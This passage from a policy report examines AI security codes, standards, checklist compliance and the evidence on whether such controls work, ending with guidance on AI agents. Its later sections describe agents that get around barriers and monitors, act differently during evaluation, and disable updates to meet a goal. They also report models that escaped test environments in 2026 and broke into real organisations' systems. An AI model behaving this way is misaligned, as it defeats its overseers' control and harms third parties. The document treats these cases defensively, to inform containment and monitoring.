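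Insurers create a similar risk through their questionnaires. In *Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022), Travelers asked a US federal court to cancel a customer's cyber policy after a ransomware attack, alleging that the customer had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication. The two sides then agreed to cancel the policy. No law had required the customer to use multi-factor authentication, but its answer had helped it get the insurance. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, an insurer may reduce a payment if a business carelessly misstated its risks, and may cancel the policy if the business did so deliberately or recklessly.

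It is unclear how often insurers ask about AI agents. If one asked the retailer whether its agent had "least privilege", a plain "yes" would be risky, because the agent might just have the same role as the clerks, which could allow more than it needs. The retailer would be safer stating which emails the agent can read and how much it can refund.

### From a UK code to a European standard

A supplier with fifty customers may face fifty versions of the same security clause. A shared standard can replace many of them. In its May 2024 call for views, the UK government proposed to publish a voluntary code and then use it as the basis for a global standard. It published the revised Code in January 2025 and took it to the standards body ETSI.

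ETSI first issued the text in April 2025 as a technical specification, which its members could approve. The European standard, EN 304 223, took until December because national standards bodies across Europe had to vote on it. Those bodies also have to adopt it as a national standard.

The principles stayed the same, but a supplier in France or Poland can now work to the same edition as one in Britain. In return, the UK government gave up some control, because it can revise its own Code whenever it likes but needs the agreement of other ETSI members and national bodies to change the standard.

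A standard also gives auditors a fixed text to test against, although some requirements are much easier to test than others. For example, developers have to publish cryptographic hashes of their models. A customer can calculate the hash of the file it received and compare it with the published one, and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same result. An auditor can check an inventory of AI assets by picking several systems in use and seeing whether they are listed. A due diligence assessment of a supplier is harder to test, because an auditor can confirm that the document exists, but two auditors might disagree about whether it is any good.

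This fits Choi's account of NIST, whose certification programmes worked for narrow components but not for software development as a whole. Certification against the ETSI standard will probably be most reliable for requirements like the hashes. For other requirements, auditors will need an agreed method for deciding what evidence to collect and what counts as a pass. Without one, a supplier could shop around for a lenient auditor.

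EN 304 223 remains voluntary after its adoption as a European standard, and conforming to it does not provide a safe harbour. EU law offers something similar through harmonised standards. If the European Commission lists one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that meets it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act. EN 304 223 is not listed for the Act, so a company that conforms to it would still have to show separately that a high-risk system meets the Act's security requirements. Dhiman likewise warns that ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cannot stand in for legal conformity.

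### Low uptake as an argument for regulation

Companies that ignore voluntary schemes may make regulation more likely. One analyst told The Record in July 2026 that UK cyber policy often moves from consultation and research to a code of practice, then to a voluntary pledge and finally to regulation. If too few companies sign up, the government can argue that the voluntary approach has failed.

The UK has already turned parts of one voluntary security code into law. The government published the code in 2018, with thirteen guidelines for securing internet-connected consumer products such as cameras and smart speakers. ETSI turned it into a European standard in 2020. Many products still lacked basic protections, so Parliament passed a law in 2022, and since April 2024 manufacturers selling in the UK have had to meet requirements based on three of the guidelines. They may not use easily guessable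 default passwords, and they must provide a way to report vulnerabilities and state how long they will supply security updates. An inspector can check all of these quite easily. If the AI Code follows the same route, its most testable provisions, such as the one on hashes, are the most likely to become law first.

Low uptake is still a weak argument for regulation by itself, since some companies that didn't sign the Cyber Resilience Pledge may already do more than it requires. High uptake wouldn't rule out a law either, because a law adds little burden when most companies already comply. A better argument is that the people who bear the harm often have no say in the precautions. The retailer's customers can't inspect its refund agent, yet they would suffer the identity fraud. To make that case, ministers would need evidence of the precautions companies take, which a list of signatories doesn't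 provide.

The US federal government has put pressure on AI developers without passing a law. President Trump's order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models before release. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points to a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Yet the White House used export controls to block Anthropic's newest models and pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners it had approved, as PYMNTS reported. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner's (2026) analysis for the legal website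 Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, also describes the result as licensing in practice, and notes that it is unclear which models the framework covers or who has access to it. Developers without access can't tell whether the framework applies to them, whereas any developer can read the UK Code and decide not to follow it.

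## What following a list protects against and what it leaves open

A customer or a court can give an organisation a reason to follow a security list, but following it makes the organisation safer only if the items stop attacks. Researchers have tested whether the controls in the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme do this. The five areas it covers are firewalls, secure configuration, user access, malware protection and software updates. The scheme isn't about AI, but it is relevant to AI systems because an attacker who steals a developer's password may be able to change an AI agent's permissions without knowing anything about machine learning.

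### Cyber Essentials against known flaws and real breaches

In *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, Such, Ciholas and colleagues assessed the five controls against 200 software flaws, drawn at random from the 10,488 that a public database had gathered over the two years before 2015. They chose four small and medium-sized businesses, in finance, scientific services, web development and hospitality. They reviewed each business's network and settings and held interviews to work out which flaws could affect it. They did not attack the systems, because businesses of this size can't afford a separate copy for testing. For every flaw that applied, two researchers independently judged whether the controls would stop an attacker from exploiting it.

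Of the 200 flaws, 137 applied to at least one of the four businesses. The controls would have dealt fully with 95 of these (69%), partly with 40 (29%) and not at all with 2. The share fully dealt with ranged from 62% to 72% across the businesses. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the business would have remained exposed until a supplier released a patch. The two flaws that the controls would not have dealt with at all were inherent in a product and had no fix.

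The *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which DSIT commissioned from Pye Tait Consulting, gives a higher figure, crediting the controls with mitigating 99% of the flaws that attackers can exploit over the internet. It cites the technical report on the same test, *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* by Such, Vidler and colleagues (2015). The results in *Basic Cyber Hygiene* reach 99% (135 of 137 flaws) only if partly mitigated flaws are counted along with fully mitigated ones.

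Both figures apply only to attacks over the internet with readily available tools. Such and colleagues left out phishing, dishonest staff and attackers who persist against a particular target. They also assumed that the businesses applied the controls almost perfectly, including installing patches on time. A business that uses cloud services depends on the provider's security, as the retailer with the refund agent does for its rented model.

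Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, studied successful attacks using a security company's reports on 50 incidents, 45 of which had enough detail to use. For each of the 45, the researchers drew a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from the damage to the events that caused it, and marked every point where a control could have interrupted those events. In one ransomware attack, the tree had three main branches: getting into the network, spreading through it, and encrypting data and shutting down servers. Secure configuration could have blocked the attackers' tools on the way in, and a firewall could have blocked a remote connection that helped them spread.

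The five controls would have stopped most of the attacks at an early stage. Where attackers got further, organisations sometimes needed measures that Cyber Essentials leaves out, such as back-ups, staff awareness, and logging and monitoring. These judgements were made with hindsight about attacks that succeeded, so they can't show how many attacks the controls stop in ordinary use. They do point to a weakness in any list of purely preventive measures, because such a list works only if its authors anticipated the attack, whereas a back-up can help even after an unexpected one.

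### Insurance claims and the firms that choose to certify

Insurance data comes closer to measuring actual harm. Pye Tait cites a National Cyber Security Centre figure, based on 2022 claims, that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. In a later speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the government put the difference at 92% and said it could now prove the scheme improves security.

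Lower claims among certified firms don't prove that the controls work, because firms choose whether to certify and careful firms may be more likely to do so. Suppose, for illustration, that careful firms make 1 claim per 100 firms each year, careless firms make 6, and the certificate has no effect. If 95% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of uncertified ones are, certified firms will make 1.25 claims per 100 and uncertified firms 5, which is 75% fewer claims for certified firms even though the certificate does nothing. The real difference between the two groups is probably less extreme, so the controls probably account for some of the 80% or 92%, but the claims data alone can't show how much.

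Pye Tait's surveys give some idea of how the groups differ. They covered 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never certified. Current and former holders rated their concern about falling victim to an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the others. About 47% of them used some other security scheme or standard, compared with 28% of the others. And 76% of current and former holders had taken precautions beyond the five controls, which could also have reduced their claims. Certification may have caused some of these differences, since interviewees said the process had made them aware of weaknesses.

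The most common main reason firms gave for first obtaining the certificate, at 35%, was that a government contract required it. Firms that certify to win contracts may still be better organised than those that never bid for them, but their decision is weaker evidence of their attitude to security than a voluntary one would be.

The National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describe a case that is less open to this problem. One of the UK's largest wealth managers asked more than 2,800 independent partner firms to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, the version with independent testing, and security incidents fell by around 80%. The firms certified at a larger company's request, and the fall appears to be measured against their own earlier incidents. But there was no control group, and the wealth manager may have introduced other measures at the same time.

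Holders' opinions are weaker evidence. In Pye Tait's survey, 82% of holders were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, but organisations that had never certified were about as confident in their own understanding of security. Pye Tait suspects overconfidence. Only 8% of holders had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage risk from suppliers, while 57% found it too difficult to judge.

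In the survey, 42% of the 53 organisations that held ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. A company can therefore hold a well-regarded management certificate and still lack some basic protections. AI buyers should not assume that a supplier with ISO/IEC 42001 has them either.

*Mind the security gap*, a dissertation on the Cyber Essentials scheme, notes high-profile compromises at UK organisations that were certified at the time, but some breaches would happen even under a useful scheme. A short list of basics saves a small firm from working out what to do first, and the retailer would be sensible to apply the scheme's five controls before it worries about hidden text in emails.

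### Compliance score and coverage

An organisation can measure its use of a list with two ratios:

- compliance score = items met ÷ items on the list
- coverage = relevant risks that the list addresses ÷ all relevant risks

Suppose the retailer adopts a list of twelve items for its refund agent and meets all of them, for a compliance score of 100%. Its staff then write down ten risks to the agent and, for each risk, look for an item on the list that addresses it.

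| Risk | Item that addresses it |
|---|---|
| An attacker steals a developer's password | Multi-factor authentication |
| An attacker exploits an unpatched server | Prompt software updates |
| Malware infects a clerk's laptop | Malware protection |
| Someone steals the agent's credential | Credentials that expire quickly |
| Hidden text in an email triggers a large refund | Refund limit in the payment system |
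| The agent reveals other customers' emails | Access to one email thread at a time |
| Nobody notices a run of odd refunds | Daily review of the log |
| A dishonest customer claims that a parcel never came | None |
| The supplier updates the model and its behaviour changes | None |
| Clerks approve larger refunds without reading them | None |

The list addresses seven of the ten risks, so its coverage is 70%. The other five items, such as a rule on password length, protect against risks that another item already covers. If the retailer added ten more items like these, it could report a score of 22 out of 22, but coverage would still be 70%.

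Managers can calculate a compliance score from the list alone, which helps explain the score's popularity. Coverage is harder to calculate because someone first has to identify the risks. If the retailer discovers an eleventh risk that the list doesn't address, coverage falls to 64% even though the retailer is no less secure than before. Coverage figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same set of risks.

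Counting risks also treats them all as equally serious. Suppose the retailer expects the seven addressed risks to cost £30,000 a year without any controls, and the other three to cost £20,000. Weighted by cost, coverage is 60% rather than 70%. Addressing a risk also doesn't necessarily remove it. The refund limit caps what an attacker can take in one request, but the agent may still obey the hidden text.

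The 69% in *Basic Cyber Hygiene* is a coverage figure. It is the share of relevant flaws that the list fully dealt with, assuming a compliance score of nearly 100%. The study is limited to one type of risk, but it is a rare case in which researchers chose the risks independently of the list.

### *Compliance Cautions*: an audit of three American standards

Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, asked what could go wrong in an organisation that followed a standard to the letter and did nothing else. They studied three American standards, which cover federal tax information, payment card data and the electric grid. At least three researchers read each standard line by line and recorded every item that could weaken security if an organisation implemented it as written. Working independently, the researchers agreed closely, scoring about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect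 agreement. They discarded any issue they did not all agree on because, as they explain in *How to Hack Compliance*, they lacked the time to settle disputes.

They found 148 issues and sorted them by root cause:

| Standard | Controls | Issues | Data vulnerability | Unenforceable control | Under-defined process | Ambiguous specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax information (IRS Publication 1075) | 309 | 81 | 37 | 3 | 27 | 14 |
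| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | 851 | 46 | 7 | 0 | 29 | 10 |
| Electric grid (NERC CIP 007-6) | 79 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 45 | 3 | 76 | 24 |

A data vulnerability is an item that exposes sensitive information if an organisation follows it. The tax standard, for instance, let technicians restore a system after an attack from an unchecked back-up, which might contain the attacker's software. An unenforceable control is one that nobody can apply as written. The same standard called for guards and badge-controlled doors, which are impractical for staff working from home.

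An under-defined process lacks a necessary instruction. The payment card standard required companies to fix weaknesses found in security tests but set no deadline and did not specify who was responsible. An ambiguous specification can be read in more than one way. The tax standard required a review of the access policy after any "significant change", so a reviewer could avoid the work by deciding that no change was significant.

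The researchers then showed 49 of the issues to four people who worked with the standards. Two were compliance officials at New York City Cyber Command, one worked for a member of the payment card standards council, and one had helped write the grid standards. They confirmed 36 issues from their own experience, judged 10 plausible and rejected 3.

| Standard | Issues shown | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
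|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax information | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

The 73% confirmation rate applies to the 49 issues the experts reviewed and can't be extended to all 148. The experts had limited time, so the researchers gave priority to the most serious issues instead of choosing a random sample. The experts saw 25 of the 28 issues rated high or extremely high risk, but only 24 of the 120 rated moderate or low. The rate also varied widely between standards. The grid expert confirmed only one of nine issues and explained that other documents in the same set of standards make the wider system more secure. With only one or two experts per standard, the results depend heavily on their individual experience.

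The New York officials dismissed a concern about the names of taxpayers' relatives because the city encrypts whole tax records. But the standard didn't explicitly protect those names, so an organisation that did only what the standard required might still have the problem. The researchers also had no way to count the issues they missed. The grid expert pointed out another issue: smaller power stations have to meet fewer requirements, so attackers can use public information to find them and target the controls they may lack.

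These standards were mandatory and were not about AI. Grid companies faced fines of up to $1 million a day, and card companies could charge a non-compliant business $5,000 to $100,000 a month. Such penalties give staff a strong reason to do exactly what the list requires and no more. All four experts had seen auditors use the documents as line-by-line checklists. An organisation that reads voluntary AI guidance for its own benefit has less reason to do only what is listed, but one whose contract makes the guidance binding may face similar pressure. The number of issues found in these standards cannot be used as an estimate for AI documents.

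Stevens and colleagues give the example of the American retailer Target. Auditors certified it under the payment card standard in September 2013, and it suffered a massive data breach that November. The standard may have lacked a control that would have stopped the attackers, which would be a problem of coverage. But Target may also have let a control lapse after the audit, or the auditors may have missed a fault. In either of the last two cases, Target's true compliance score was below 100% when the attackers arrived, and we can learn little about the list from the breach.

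### A similar audit of AI frameworks

Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, applied the same approach to three AI documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). Five researchers read them line by line and identified 136 security concerns. Four industry experts then reviewed some of these, with the most serious again given priority.

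The researchers also turned the concerns into scores. They rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, then combined the ratings as follows:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Risk Score | Probability × severity |
| Risk Severity Index | Sum of all Risk Scores ÷ number of concerns |
| Root Cause Vulnerability Score | Risk Scores from one root cause ÷ all Risk Scores |
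| Attack Vector Potential Index | For each root cause, its share of the concerns × its Root Cause Vulnerability Score; then add the results |
| Compliance-Security Gap Percentage | Concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns × 100 |

A concern that is "likely" (4) and "critical" (3) has a Risk Score of 12 out of a possible 20. The researchers reported these results, to which the last column adds the gap percentage that follows from their own counts of high and extremely high concerns:

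| Framework | Concerns | Risk Severity Index | Attack Vector Potential Index | Gap as published | Gap from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 10.54 | 0.29 | 69.23% | 62.8% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 9.21 | 0.51 | 75.00% | 60.7% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 10.10 | 0.30 | 80.00% | 63.3% |

Madhavan and colleagues conclude that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks "unaddressed", but their formula doesn't support this. They count a concern as unaddressed if they rated it high or extremely high, whether or not the framework deals with it elsewhere. The figure is also a percentage of the faults the auditors found, not of the risks an organisation faces, so it doesn't show how much the framework fails to cover. A framework with two faults, both serious, would score 100%, while one with fifty serious faults and fifty minor ones would score 50%.

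The published percentages also don't match the counts. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* counts 49 of the 78 concerns about NIST's framework as high or extremely high, which is 62.8%, but later gives the figure as 56.41%. One table also swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI. When the percentages are recalculated from the counts, the three frameworks are within three percentage points of each other, so the apparent ranking disappears.

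The Attack Vector Potential Index mostly measures how unevenly a framework's concerns fall into categories, although it is meant to measure exposure to attack. ALTAI had 19 under-defined processes, 5 ambiguous specifications and 4 data vulnerabilities. If concerns in each category are equally severe on average, the index is (19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)², or 0.51, which matches the published value. The same calculation gives the published values for the other two frameworks. A document with one trivial concern would get the highest possible index, 1.0, because all its concerns would be in one category. ALTAI's index is high because about two-thirds of its concerns had the same root cause, under-defined processes.

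The average Root Cause Vulnerability Score is even less informative. Each framework's scores are shares of a total, so they add up to 1 and their average is always 1 divided by the number of root causes. The average is 0.33 for ALTAI, whose concerns had three root causes, and 0.25 for the other frameworks, which had four. The Risk Severity Index does reflect the ratings, but an auditor who recorded many extra minor faults would lower a framework's average and make it look safer.

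The list of concerns is more useful than the scores. The auditors agreed closely on which items were problems, and many of their examples are easy to check. NIST's material mentions "acceptable limits" without defining them and "regular tracking" without giving a method or frequency. The ICO toolkit suggests that organisations map how data flows through their systems but doesn't require it. Madhavan and colleagues illustrate the dangers with real incidents, including a 2015 breach at the insurer Anthem and a 2017 leak at the internet company Cloudflare. Both happened before NIST published its AI framework in 2023, so they can't be the result of following it.

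### Whether it is fair to fault a voluntary framework for omissions

Madhavan and colleagues object that many organisations use the three documents as security guides, although two of the three were written mainly to protect rights or promote trustworthy AI. They cite other publications as evidence of this use and did not measure it themselves. They do not claim that the documents fail at their original purposes.

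Some detail is missing because the issuer deliberately left the decision to the reader. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) points out that NIST's framework is for organisations of every size and sector and isn't tied to a particular use. If a hospital copies "acceptable limits" into its own policy and never sets the limits, the mistake is the hospital's. Similarly, the ICO toolkit is voluntary, so it cannot make data mapping compulsory.

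Other criticisms are fair even when a document is voluntary. An item that leaves a careful reader worse off, such as the advice on restoring back-ups, is a fault in any list. So is vagueness that helps no one. NIST could suggest how often a high-risk system needs tracking without binding anybody, much as the implementation guide for the UK Code suggests how often counts as "regularly". An issuer also deserves criticism if it promises more in its publicity than the guidance can achieve, as happened in the press release for Singapore's guidelines.

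An organisation can choose a document without deciding who is to blame for its gaps. If NIST's framework has too little on data poisoning for a company that trains its own models, that company needs a second source, even if NIST's decision to cover the topic briefly was reasonable.

### Six ways that checklist use fails

An organisation that treats a list as the whole of security can go wrong in several ways. In the table, "documented" means that someone has recorded the weakness in an AI document or tool, not that it has led to an attack.

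| Failure | AI example | Documented or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The draft UK Code had no principle on disposing of data and models | Documented in the consultation |
| Ambiguity | Singapore's draft addendum called for "adequate" human oversight of agents | Documented in a response to the consultation |
| Poor fit | A developer searches a database of software flaws for problems with its model's training data | The database's limits are documented; the developer's mistake is inferred |
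| Controls that interact badly | A log stores emails that the agent's permissions were meant to protect | Inferred |
| Effort timed to audits | A company tests its agent only before the annual audit | Inferred from standards outside AI |
| False confidence | A buyer treats a high benchmark score as proof of security | The limits of benchmarks are documented; the buyer's mistake is inferred |

Omissions are harder to spot than ambiguity. A reader can see that somebody has to define "adequate", but nothing on the page points to a missing item. Ambiguity becomes dangerous when nobody notices that a term can be read in more than one way. For example, the retailer's developers and its auditor might both tick the box for "least privilege" while interpreting it differently.

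Poor fit arises when a control was designed for a different kind of system. Many security programmes tell staff to check their software against public lists of known flaws. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) argues that the main lists suit fixed faults in program code and lack support for systems whose behaviour depends on data. A developer could find nothing about its model on such a list and still have poisoned training data. The same problem limits how far the Cyber Essentials research applies to AI. Such and colleagues drew their 200 flaws from one of these lists, so their 69% figure does not measure how well the controls work against prompt injection.

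One sensible control can also undermine another. The retailer's agent can read only one email thread at a time, and the payment system keeps a log for the auditors. If that log stores the full text of every email and the whole finance team can open it, a thief with one finance password can read more than a thief who takes over the agent. The retailer can avoid this by logging a reference number for each email instead of its text.

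Stevens and colleagues found cases outside AI in which an audit rule discouraged a safeguard. Under the payment card standard, assessors ran certain extra checks only if a company had automated monitoring, so a company could avoid those checks by not having it. The researchers rated this as a low risk. Electric grid operators were reluctant to add a separate machine for storing logs, partly because another device could mean another fine. The grid standard required only 90 days of logs, although some attackers stay in a network for years.

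Some organisations subject to mandatory standards also time their security work to audits. A payment card assessor told Stevens and colleagues that companies often delay repairs, then put one or two people on the work full-time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. New York's compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for a tax-data audit. This approach would be particularly unsuitable for AI because a supplier can update a model at any time. If the retailer ran its refund tests only before a yearly audit and the supplier changed the model a month after the audit, the agent could run for eleven months without its new behaviour being tested.

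Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, can give false confidence, as a list can. In *On AI Security*, Schneier recommends a report that rejects maximising a security benchmark score as a way to secure an AI system. One of the report's reasons is that security is a property of the whole system. A model might resist every malicious prompt in a test and still be connected to a payment system with no refund limit.

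It isn't clear that following a list generally makes organisations complacent. In Pye Tait's surveys, organisations with experience of Cyber Essentials worried more about attacks than those without it, and most had gone beyond the scheme's five controls. However, 91% said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected against common, unsophisticated attacks. The evidence about known flaws and real breaches largely justifies that confidence. The same confidence would be misplaced for prompt injection, which none of the five controls prevents, although restricting what an agent can access will limit the damage.

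## How guidance falls behind the technology and is revised

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014, before businesses used language models, so it had no reason to include prompt injection. Guidance can suit the systems in use when it is written and still not cover later ones. AI agents are a good case to study because security agencies published advice before agents were common, while they were spreading, and after some had caused trouble.

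### What three documents advise about agents

The joint Guidelines of November 2023, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2023) also published, define machine-learning applications as software that finds patterns in data and generates predictions, recommendations or decisions. The definition doesn't mention actions, but one item in the design advice recommends that, if an AI component has to trigger actions such as amending files, the provider should restrict the possible actions and add fail-safes if necessary. An engineer could still apply that advice to an agent today, but would have to work out alone how to identify the agent to other systems or how far one agent should trust another.

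The UK Code of January 2025 made part of this a requirement. Developers and system operators "shall" give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and they must assess the risk of those permissions. *Careful adoption*, published by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in May 2026, is entirely about agents.

| Subject | Joint Guidelines, November 2023 | UK Code, January 2025 | *Careful adoption*, May 2026 |
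|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Restrict the actions that an AI component can trigger | Grant only necessary permissions and assess their risk | Give each agent its own identity, access limited to its task and credentials that expire |
| Human control | Add fail-safes if necessary | Build in ways for people to oversee the system | Require human approval for high-impact actions, and don't let the agent decide when approval is needed |
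| Unexpected behaviour | Consider its effects when modelling threats | Look for it in the logs | Test for shortcuts, and compare what an agent reports with what it did |
| Testing | Attack the system before release to find weaknesses | Test before deployment, ideally with independent testers | Use a sandbox (a closed test environment) and check whether the agent can get around barriers and monitors |

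The 2026 document also describes ways an agent can go wrong without an attacker. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart. Agents may also behave differently during evaluation, which makes a good test result less reassuring.

The agencies acknowledged that their advice on agents was incomplete. They called the relevant standards immature and warned that existing evaluation methods only partly reproduce real conditions. They recommended OWASP's and MITRE's lists of attacks as up-to-date sources on agent risks, but later cautioned that these lists focus on language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. Their further reading includes an OWASP Top 10 for agents, which they did not mention when giving this warning.

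The guidance recommends that, until standards mature, organisations assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put containment and the ability to reverse actions ahead of efficiency. This general advice may last longer than the details because it doesn't depend on any particular model or attack.

### The summer of 2026 and the documents that followed

During the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers reported that models had escaped their test environments and broken into real organisations' systems. According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), many of the companies' own researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. Nobody has a count, and the wide range is a sign of how little the developers could see.

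The British government's AI Security Institute published a report on an incident. The report treated human checks and sound security habits as essential for containing the harm, according to *Cyber roundup*, a briefing from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' professional body. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) followed with interim advice on 20 August.

In August, the NCSC advised organisations to work out how much autonomy a system needs before deploying it. For riskier uses, it recommended running the agent in a sandbox, blocking network connections by default and allowing only the necessary ones. It also said organisations should be able to stop the agent immediately. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports two warnings that apply to any buyer of an agent: the safeguards built into a model may be bypassed or prove too weak, and an agent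 may find faults in the controls around it. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* notes that the centre had been researching agents for some time and was preparing formal guidance with partners.

In September, the Australian Signals Directorate turned to the harness in its advice. The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and controls what it can do with them. *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses* describes it as affecting security, governance and operational risk. According to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*, the directorate considers prompt injection impossible to fix and urges organisations to use controls in the harness. The retailer's refund limit in the payment system is based on the same reasoning.

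The US agencies published the Key Practices in mid-October. Johnson calls them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments in which developers test models. The NSA (2026) says the practices address harms such as agents contacting systems they were not allowed to use, moving sensitive data, and exploiting vulnerabilities to gain access. In its press release, the agency "strongly" encourages all organisations using the technology to adopt the practices, but their stated audience is the much smaller group of organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. A dentist who uses an agent to take bookings, for example, can safely ignore most of the practices.

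### Which risks were new

It would be easy to conclude from this sequence that the earlier guidance had missed the danger. For the most part it hadn't.

| Weakness | Advice before the summer | What the later documents added |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can reach more than its task requires | Least privilege, in 2023 and in more detail in May 2026 | Infrastructure that is used once and discarded; network access by strict allowlist |
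| An agent gets around its restrictions | Tests of its ability to do so, in May 2026 | An instruction to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses |
| Nobody notices | Continuous monitoring, in May 2026 | Checks that the monitors themselves work and are secure |
| Staff don't know how to respond | Incident plans in 2023; tested procedures for agents in May 2026 | Drills and severity criteria for control incidents |
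| An agent under test damages another organisation | Little | Ways for outsiders to report it, coordination with those affected, notice to government |
| An agent nearly causes an incident | Little | A definition of a "near-miss", so that organisations can record and learn from it |

In the first four rows, a developer could have reduced its risk by following advice that was already public. Cyber security experts told Johnson's publication, CyberScoop, that the companies' test environments had lacked both the technical controls and the outside monitoring that the Key Practices recommend. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also contributed to the 2023 Guidelines, so they probably knew about the advice. However, the experts were speaking about the incidents in general, and only an investigation of each one could establish which missing control mattered. *Careful adoption* was also at most a few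 months old when the models escaped.

The last two rows come closer to a real gap. *Careful adoption* recommends simulated environments so that agents can learn the effects of their actions "without causing real security harm", which treats the test environment as safe. It also describes five hypothetical incidents, all with damage inside the deploying organisation and its connected systems. A developer could have planned for all five without deciding whom to contact if its model broke into a third party's server.

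Failure to follow guidance and gaps in the guidance need different remedies. A company that never isolated its agents gains little from more advice to do so, and instead needs money, staff or pressure from customers. If the guidance left something out, even a diligent company needs new advice.

Many ordinary organisations have yet to act on the older advice. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, found that 71% of organisations had not run exercises for AI incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*). The NCSC had already advised organisations, before its August post, to plan for agents' failures, misuse and loss of control (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*). The 71% may include organisations that barely use AI and others that never saw the advice, so the figure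 is a better measure of readiness than of how many organisations ignored the advice.

Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, makes the same complaint from experience in *Thought for the week*, writing that many organisations have well-tested plans for ransomware and stolen data but few have updated them for AI. Hengesbaugh recommends a framework that an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, published in autumn 2025. Law firms earn fees from updating such plans, but the framework's date supports the point that advice was available well before the summer.

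### What the October practices leave for later

The US agencies list a common way to score incident severity among their topics for future work. This matters because NIST and its partners write that some practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity. For now, they advise each organisation to establish its own scoring. Suppose a model under test sends one unauthorised message to an outside server. One developer might score that as trivial and tell nobody, while another treats it as serious and notifies the government. Both could say they had followed the practices, but nobody could usefully compare their incident totals.

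Another topic is how to use AI systems to test the controls around critical systems by attacking them. The agencies want humans and AI systems to test controls before use, but they restrict AI testers to cases where straying outside the task could not harm a critical system. An electricity company can't be sure of meeting that condition near its live equipment. It can still use human testers, and it can build a separate copy of the equipment for AI testers, but the agencies have not yet given a method for using AI testers closer to the live equipment.

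The agencies also recommend independent auditors but don't settle who is qualified. Critics complain that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the two companies don't use established incident response firms. Those firms know how to investigate a break-in but may have less experience of how a model behaves under test, so a developer might reasonably hire both kinds of organisation.

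How best to monitor AI systems is also unsettled. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there was too much data for people to read. ICAEW's account of the British incident report gives more weight to human vigilance than to technical barriers when agents are more capable. Both may be right, since a person can't read every log entry but can decide whether a strange one justifies stopping the test. Experts who spoke to CyberScoop favoured a combination of people, technical controls and AI monitors.

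General incident guidance will also need revision. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, argues that frameworks such as NIST's SP 800-61 don't adequately cover systems whose reasons for acting nobody can observe. A company that can't tell which part of an agent misbehaved may have to shut down far more than necessary. NIST held a workshop on such incidents on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report on 2 November. The report's areas for future work include updating SP 800-61 and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. The last revision of SP 800-61, its third, came out in 2025, 13 years after the second, so organisations shouldn't wait for the fourth.

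### Whether the practices neglect the victims

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the Key Practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells incident response to organisations that have suffered a break-in. Mitiga would benefit if more potential victims felt unprepared, which is a reason to check the criticism against the Key Practices.

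One of the agencies' ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties. Another is for developers to set up channels in advance through which outsiders can report incidents and provide information. Such a channel would help a company that notices strange traffic from an AI laboratory reach someone who can stop it.

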